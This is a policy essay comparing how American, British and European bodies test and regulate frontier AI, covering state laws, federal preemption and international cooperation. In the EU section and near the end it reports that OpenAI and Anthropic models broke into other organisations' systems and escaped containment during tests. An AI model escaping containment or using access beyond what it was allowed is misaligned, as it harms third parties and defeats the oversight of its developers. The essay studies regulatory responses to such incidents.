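This is encouraging but limited evidence. The developers wrote those documents and could choose what to include. The listed vulnerabilities may not have been repaired, and CAISI may have reported others in confidence. The comparison also comes from a single publication, whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, is a large supporter of AI safety work. Nobody has yet seen what happens if AISI finds a danger that would force a developer to drop a major product and the developer disagrees. AISI could warn ministers but could not stop the release.

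### The European Union: one authority with all the powers

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to do nearly everything that CAISI and AISI cannot. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three main powers over developers of general-purpose models:

- It can demand documents and information.
- It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary.
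- It can require a developer to reduce a risk, and in extreme cases restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it.

The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies if the company refuses to provide information, gives misleading answers or blocks an evaluation. The Commission can also accept a developer's promise to address a serious risk and make the promise legally binding.

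Before August, the Commission had no enforcement powers and could only request access to models. It sought access to Mythos for months before Anthropic agreed in June, according to The Next Web. Before Anthropic agreed, a Commission spokesman said the AI Office would make sure it got access once it had enforcement powers, if access was still needed, IAPP reported.

The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Requests about security went to roughly ten companies with the most advanced models, and requests about copyright and training data went to roughly twenty, the commissioner Henna Virkkunen said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The copyright rules cover every general-purpose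 model, while the strictest safety rules cover only the most advanced ones. This explains the difference without assuming, as Tabarrok might, that copyright owners lobby better than potential victims of catastrophe.

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests in the summer. The companies voluntarily gave the EU's AI Office some documents, but the office judged them insufficient, according to Euronews reporting cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In November the office sent both companies more specific questions. They had to describe every case in which a model escaped containment, say whether it affected the EU, and explain what they had changed as a result, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Independent scientists on the AI Act scientific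 panel helped write the questions.

As of December 6, the European Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic and had not opened a formal investigation. Bloomberg's sources expected it to open one into each company in December or January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

That is not unusually slow, since the Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, about four months after the law began to apply to the largest platforms. But critics want faster work. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said enforcement was below the level he wanted, and that the AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people. A report cited by Christoph recommends at least 160 staff to supervise these models by 2030.

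The Commission may also lack legal authority over the incidents. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, and both companies' models escaped during tests. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans think the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 partly supports this view, because it requires developers of the riskiest models to assess dangers that arise from development as well as from sale and use. Until a court decides, it will be unclear how far the Act applies inside a laboratory, where some of the worst accidents could begin.

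Legal power has also not given the Commission a full picture of incidents. Virkkunen said that companies had reported some, as the Act requires, but that her officials had learned of others from the press. She added that developers sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). A fine can persuade a company to hand over its records, but the company may have no record of what its agents did.

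### Should the tester also be the enforcer?

The three governments have combined testing and enforcement in different ways.

| | CAISI (US) | AISI (UK) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it compel access to a model? | No | No | Yes |
| Can it fine a developer or restrict a model? | No; the Commerce Department has used export controls | No | Yes |
| What became of its findings in 2026? | Unpublished since June | Developers published some of them | None yet on the summer's escapes |
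| Who can ignore it? | Developers and other agencies | Developers | Nobody within its legal reach |

A developer has a reason to hide things from a tester that can also enforce rules. Suppose testing would uncover a flaw, and repairing it early would save the developer $20 million. If the tester has no enforcement powers, the developer gains by cooperating. If the finding also brings a 10% chance of a ban that would cost $500 million, cooperating has an expected cost of $50 million, more than the savings, and the developer will do no more than the law demands. Even a law that makes the developer hand over a model cannot easily make its engineers say where they would look for weaknesses.

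A tester that cannot require fixes or block a release fails when fixing a flaw would cost the developer more than leaving it. If the flaw would mostly hurt other people and fixing it would delay a profitable model, the developer can release the model without the fix.

The EU's fines discourage developers from refusing to answer the Commission's questions. The Commission can fine a developer with annual turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million for refusing, which is also the maximum fine if the answer proves a serious breach. A vague or incomplete answer is more tempting than a refusal, because the Commission can fine the developer for it only after discovering that something is missing.

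Politicians also have reasons to withhold findings. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, whose members are political appointees, and it has to deal with American companies. Trump threatened the EU with tariffs after it fined Google in July, The Next Web reported, and Bloomberg notes that formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could worsen relations. If an alarming test result can start a trade dispute, someone in Brussels will have a reason to want it delayed. But separating testing from enforcement is not enough to protect the tester, since American politicians suppressed the findings of one that had no enforcement powers.

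Aviation has a better arrangement. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began asking pilots to report their own mistakes, but pilots did not trust an agency that could take away their licences. NASA, the space agency, took over collecting the reports in 1976 and removes the names. The FAA still punishes serious violations, but it learns about many small errors that pilots would otherwise keep to themselves.

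The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes. It can compel witnesses to testify and demand documents, but it cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft. It publishes its recommendations, and the transport secretary must respond within 90 days to those addressed to the department. An official who rejects one must say so publicly, and will find it hard to defend the decision if another plane crashes for the same reason.

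A government could test AI in much the same way. A public tester would have a legal right of access and a duty to publish, and a separate regulator would have to respond to each serious finding by a deadline. Developers would still have reason to worry about the findings, since the regulator could act on them. But the tester would not collect fines or settle trade disputes, so it would have less reason to bend its conclusions. Emergencies would need an exception, because 90 days is far too long to wait if AI agents are already attacking hospitals.

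### Can the law protect public testers from politics?

Supporters of CAISI want Congress to write its duties into law, which would make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish the centre. Some lawmakers also want to move it out of the Commerce Department, whose job is to promote economic growth, perhaps to the Department of Energy, which has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. Moving it would do little to reduce political pressure, since the president appoints the head of every department.

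Congress has limited power to protect a director's job, because the Supreme Court held in *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020) that the president must be free to dismiss the single director of an agency with substantial executive power. A duty to publish is probably more useful. If the law required CAISI to release a summary of every assessment within, say, 90 days, a president could replace the director but could not lawfully order the next one to withhold the summaries. Each summary could state the result and the kind of test but leave out anything that would help an attacker.

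Publishing results also addresses part of the public-choice argument, because capture is easiest when only the industry is paying attention. Journalists, rival companies and foreign governments could notice if a regulator ignored a bad result or singled out one developer for a fault that others shared. Publication would do little about underfunding, though people may find it easier to defend an agency whose work they can see.

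Winter and Bullock want governments to build up information and expertise before imposing many restrictions. This suits the way American law tends to change. Charlie Bullock told Transformer that he expects long quiet periods interrupted by bursts of legislation after somebody gets frightened or hurt. Legislators will then write rules using whatever knowledge the government has already gathered. If it has gathered little, they are likely to repeat June's export restrictions, which a few powerful people improvised in private.

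Sceptics have two good replies. Expertise is a public good with few voters behind it, so a government that promises to build capacity first may never do so. And a state that has learned to monitor AI closely may use that knowledge for purposes nobody approved, as Coyne would expect. A catastrophe could also come before the government is ready.

Governments may need to compel developers to share information, since Australia learned about the Medicare breach only when OpenAI chose to report it. A better version of Winter and Bullock's strategy would start with compulsory incident reports, legal access for testers and protection for whistleblowers. These measures restrict what developers may hide but leave them mostly free to decide what to build. The EU already has some of them, including a secure channel for employees to report possible violations. Governments should also have the power to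 stop a release, but only to prevent the few harms that could not be repaired later.

### A state can be too strong and too weak

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" between a state too weak to keep order and one too strong for society to control. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier apply this idea to AI systems that can do most human work. Such systems could make a state either too weak or too strong for liberty to survive.

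A government could use AI to watch people and to make decisions that officials now make. Officials sometimes refuse an unjust order, or bend a rule that would be cruel in a particular case, and an automated agency might do neither. AI could also give companies, criminals and ordinary citizens abilities that the state cannot match. If courts and police become much slower than the people they deal with, the public may turn to private protection instead, which would weaken the state further.

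Tabarrok and Coyne mainly fear a state that is too strong, while Huemer fears one too weak to stop a single determined killer. The American government showed some of both problems in 2026. It restricted two of the world's most advanced models within days, yet it could not keep a director at its testing centre or require a developer to take a hacking test. More money for CAISI would help with the weakness, but courts and legislators also need to be able to demand the evidence behind an export order whose reasons remain secret.

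## Which level of government should hold each task?

CAISI and AISI belong to national governments, and the AI Office is part of the European Union. But California and New York have passed their own laws for frontier AI developers, and testing institutes cooperate across borders. The best level of government for a task depends partly on how separate efforts combine.

Economists usually assume that contributions to a public good add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities. In the first, everyone gets only what the weakest contributor provides, as when three towns each maintain one section of a flood wall and water comes in over the lowest section. In the second, everyone gets what the best contributor provides, as when three laboratories look for the same vaccine and one good vaccine is enough.

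Suppose three countries make efforts of 10, 6 and 1. The table shows how much protection they all get under each rule, and what happens if one country does a little more.

| What counts | Protection for everyone | If the largest effort rises to 11 | If the smallest effort rises to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The total | 17 | 18 | 18 |
| The weakest effort | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The best effort | 10 | 11 | 10 |

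When everyone's protection depends only on the country that does the least, the leading country gains nothing by doing more at home. It would do better to pay for extra effort in that country, where one more unit would double everyone's protection.

The rule also changes the temptation to free ride. A town that lets its section of the wall sink will flood along with its neighbours, so it gains little by shirking. But a country that expects somebody else to find the vaccine can stop looking. Hirshleifer concluded that the shortfall in voluntary effort is smaller than usual when the weakest contribution determines the outcome, and larger when the best one does. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found the same pattern.

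The encouraging result about flood walls depends on every town wanting to stay dry. But a country that earns money by hosting a dangerous AI service, and expects the harm to occur abroad, has a reason to keep its effort at 1.

### Whose effort counts in AI safety?

The benefit from published safety methods depends mostly on the most successful single effort to develop one. If Britain pays for a reliable way to detect deception in AI models and publishes it, developers everywhere can use it without a treaty. A company or a charity could do the same.

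Keeping a dangerous AI service unavailable depends on the jurisdiction with the weakest controls. If nineteen countries ban a model that helps people design viruses but a twentieth lets a company sell it online, people in all twenty can probably get access to it. The value of incident data depends mostly on the total number of reports. If one country has 20 reports of escaped AI agents and another has 30, pooling them may reveal a pattern that neither country would see alone.

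The table extends this reasoning to all eight AI safety tasks.

| Task | Whose effort counts most | Level that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Punishing harmful users | Each area's own police; for gangs that can move, the weakest country's | State or local, with national help against gangs abroad |
| Imposing duties on developers | The weakest place where a frontier developer could work | National, backed by agreements between countries |
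| Testing models | The best tester that has access to the model | National |
| Building tests and measurement methods | The best, though several teams add more | National institutes working together |
| Safety research | The best | Any |
| Collecting incident and threat information | The total | Any, if governments pool the results |
| Shared defences | The best at writing a repair; every owner at installing it | Any for the repair, national for a duty to install it |
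| Licensing inspectors | The weakest licensing body whose approval others accept | National |

Few tasks fit these rules exactly. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, treats Hirshleifer's two cases as extremes, with "weaker link" and "better shot" situations between them. Safety research is an example of a better-shot task. If one team has a 30% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of three such teams, working independently, solves it is about 66%. A country should therefore not close its programme merely because another country has a larger one.

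The jurisdiction with the weakest laws also matters less if it has no advanced chips or AI companies, because nobody could train a frontier model there. An agreement among a few countries might cover most of the danger for now, but it would cover less once a developer published a model's weights. Fifty incident reports about one flaw are only slightly more useful than a few good ones, and governments cannot easily combine reports that define an incident differently.

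### AI safety as a global public good

In March 2025 sixteen researchers from Britain, China and elsewhere applied the theory of public goods to AI safety at the global level, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues). They explained what calling AI safety a global public good can clarify, but did not recommend particular policies.

If the risk of an AI catastrophe falls, every country benefits and none can be excluded. But the computing power, money and skilled researchers needed to reduce that risk are scarce, and whoever has them can keep them from others. A government can therefore contribute to safety worldwide without sharing its computers.

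The paper also applies Olson's idea of a privileged group to states, since a great power may gain enough from a safety measure to pay for it alone. This possibility is more hopeful for research, where the result depends on the best single effort, than for rules. Blomquist and colleagues class shared safety standards as a good that depends on everyone's combined effort, like limits on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But they also warn that developers may move to places with lighter rules, which is a weakest-link problem.

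They worry that if the label makes AI safety everybody's job, the few companies and states that create most of the danger could more easily avoid blame. Companies might also spend less on safety research if they had to give away the results.

Their other main caution is about fairness. Developing countries have had little part in writing safety rules and may fear that the rules will slow their access to useful AI. Poor countries raised a similar objection to limits on carbon emissions, and the United Nations climate convention therefore included the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all countries have duties, but different ones.

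Hirshleifer's rules give rich countries a selfish reason to accept that principle. If a dangerous service could operate from a country that cannot afford a regulator, other countries protect themselves by helping to pay for one. Demanding equal spending from a country with no AI industry would be unfair and probably useless.

Blomquist and colleagues also point out that nuclear, aviation and food safety rules developed within countries or regions before they became international. Governments can start making AI safety rules the same way, and several American states already have.

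### Can Washington override the states?

California's SB 53 has been in effect since January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* and Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* describe the main differences between the two laws.

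| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | Usually 72 hours |
| Largest fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Notable addition | Protection for whistleblowers | A state office where large developers must register |

New York's law covers any frontier model that operates in the state, wherever its developer is based, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

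President Trump tried to discourage such laws with a December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He argued that a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" burdens companies, especially start-ups. He ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to deny some broadband money to states whose laws it judged onerous. He also asked for a draft federal law that would override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety and a state's own use of AI.

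A president cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override one through preemption, the principle that a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law. In July 2025, however, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that in the year to late November 2026, the main attempts to override state AI laws came from the executive branch, and none was a statute.

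Pressure from Washington may still have led states to weaken or drop AI laws. Trump's order singled out Colorado's 2024 AI law. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over the law, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a milder one before any court had ruled. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill much like California's law. It passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

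Congress is now considering two forms of preemption. The Great American AI Act, the House draft that would license inspectors, would override state laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said on November 22 that Congress could still pass it in 2026 (Townhall, *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI*, 2026).

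The July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19, its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, outlined an alternative in which federal law would set a minimum, or "floor", and stricter state laws would remain in force. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte has not accepted the change, but that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and Trahan may go ahead without him.

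### One national rule or many experiments?

The most common argument for a single national rule is the cost of complying with separate state rules. If all fifty states required their own safety reports, and each report cost $1 million a year, a developer with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 10% of it on reports. Only California, New York and Illinois currently have such laws in force or about to take effect, and three reports would cost that developer 0.6% of its revenue.

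The Center for Data Innovation's *New York's AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation* (January 2026) argued that New York had added friction to the national market. A month later, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) concluded that California and New York had largely converged and that the feared extra burden had not appeared, at least for frontier AI. According to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), all three states let developers meet some state duties by following a federal standard that is at least roughly as strict. A federal standard could therefore remove much of the duplication without cancelling the state laws.

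The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of this is tax revenue that the group expects from faster AI adoption, so the figure depends on the group's assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is of little use for estimating what frontier safety laws cost.

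CCIA has a better case against inconsistent rules on the use of AI, which affect many more businesses. In Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, CCIA president Matt Schruers gives the example of online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal information they can use to do it. A small company may leave a state if it cannot work out how to comply.

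I find the argument from representation more persuasive than the one from cost. A developer is unlikely to train a separate frontier model for New York, so a strict New York law can change what people in Ohio can buy. Ohioans bear part of the burden and get part of the protection but cannot vote for New York's legislators. Congress represents everyone in the United States who is exposed to a frontier model, so it is better placed to decide how much risk they should accept.

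But Congress has not made that decision. Fiefia told the same panel that states stepped in for this reason. He called them "laboratories of democracy" that can test approaches for federal lawmakers to copy. He also objected to the three-year override, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

State experiments can answer some questions much better than others. New York will learn whether a company can write a useful incident report in 72 hours, and Illinois will learn what compulsory audits cost. But catastrophes are too rare for any state to learn from its own record which rule prevents them. A frontier developer may also follow the strictest state's rule everywhere, which would leave no group operating without that rule for comparison.

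States are also a useful backup when the federal government fails. New York has launched a centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI, with $55 million in donations and capital. This is more than three times CAISI's funding for 2026, though some of it may go on buildings and it has to last longer than a year. If the New York centre gets access to frontier models and publishes its findings, the whole country will benefit even while CAISI's stay private, because only one good tester has to publish.

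Incident reports are less useful if each state keeps its own. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states share confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would combine several small collections without waiting for Congress.

The power to stop a release has to be national. New York can keep a company from selling a model to New Yorkers, but it is unlikely to stop a developer elsewhere from publishing the weights, and copies would then reach New York too. States are well placed to handle fraud, consumer protection and harm to children because they already have laws, investigators and courts in those areas. The National Governors Association proposed a similar division in November, with the federal government overseeing national and international risks and states governing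 the use of AI in areas they already oversee, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

For duties such as incident reporting, a federal minimum seems best. It would cover people in states that have passed no such law and let New York keep its 72-hour deadline. But it would be hard to decide which law is stricter. A state might demand reports within 24 hours but define an incident so narrowly that companies report half as many incidents. Congress could avoid most such disputes by writing one definition and one reporting form, and letting states shorten the deadline.

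### What can the international network do?

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects government bodies from Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. CAISI founded it in November 2024, when CAISI and the network both had "AI Safety Institute" in their names. Britain is coordinating the network in 2026.

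The members mainly share methods. Britain, Singapore and Japan led a joint exercise in testing AI agents for problems such as leaks of sensitive information, fraud and weak cybersecurity, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance for outside testers, which covers how to choose a test, bring out a model's full abilities, keep records and make results comparable, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

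Comparable results let one institute build on another's work. If the British and Japanese institutes give a model different amounts of time and different tools, nobody can tell whether their scores differ because of the model or the test. The network's advice also helps institutes with small budgets. France's institute recommends that testers first ask what decision a result could change, then start with a light test and test further only if that finds something.

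Members of the network do not share everything. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should explain their aims and methods but withhold details that would help people build weapons, attack computers or break a model's safeguards. Each government also has its own purposes. CAISI, for example, will use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

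The network's guidance is advice and gives no member a right to test another country's models. The European Union can demand access under its own law, but Britain depends on the goodwill of developers and of the country where they are based. In 2026 the White House asked companies including Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their new models from AISI, and Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The White House reversed its position in October after Britain's AI minister lobbied against it.

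The United States and Britain are close allies and belong to the same network, but one of them temporarily cut off the other's tester. A country that wants to rely on foreign testers should therefore seek a written agreement on access and keep enough staff of its own to manage if the agreement fails.

On October 13, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a stronger international body, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The body would set standards for containing AI systems capable of hacking and keep a registry of serious incidents. Yann LeCun did not sign, and has argued that the recent escapes were mainly engineering failures. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, thinks the AI Act is sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

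LeCun's diagnosis is compatible with a containment standard, since such standards usually address engineering failures. The AI Act cannot substitute for one outside Europe's legal reach. The scientists' two proposals need very different amounts of cooperation. An incident registry would be useful even if only half the world's governments joined, because each report adds to the total. A containment standard has to cover every country where companies build such systems. China has some of the leading developers and is not in the testing network, and Trump has said he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence". Governments could start the registry now while they negotiate over containment.
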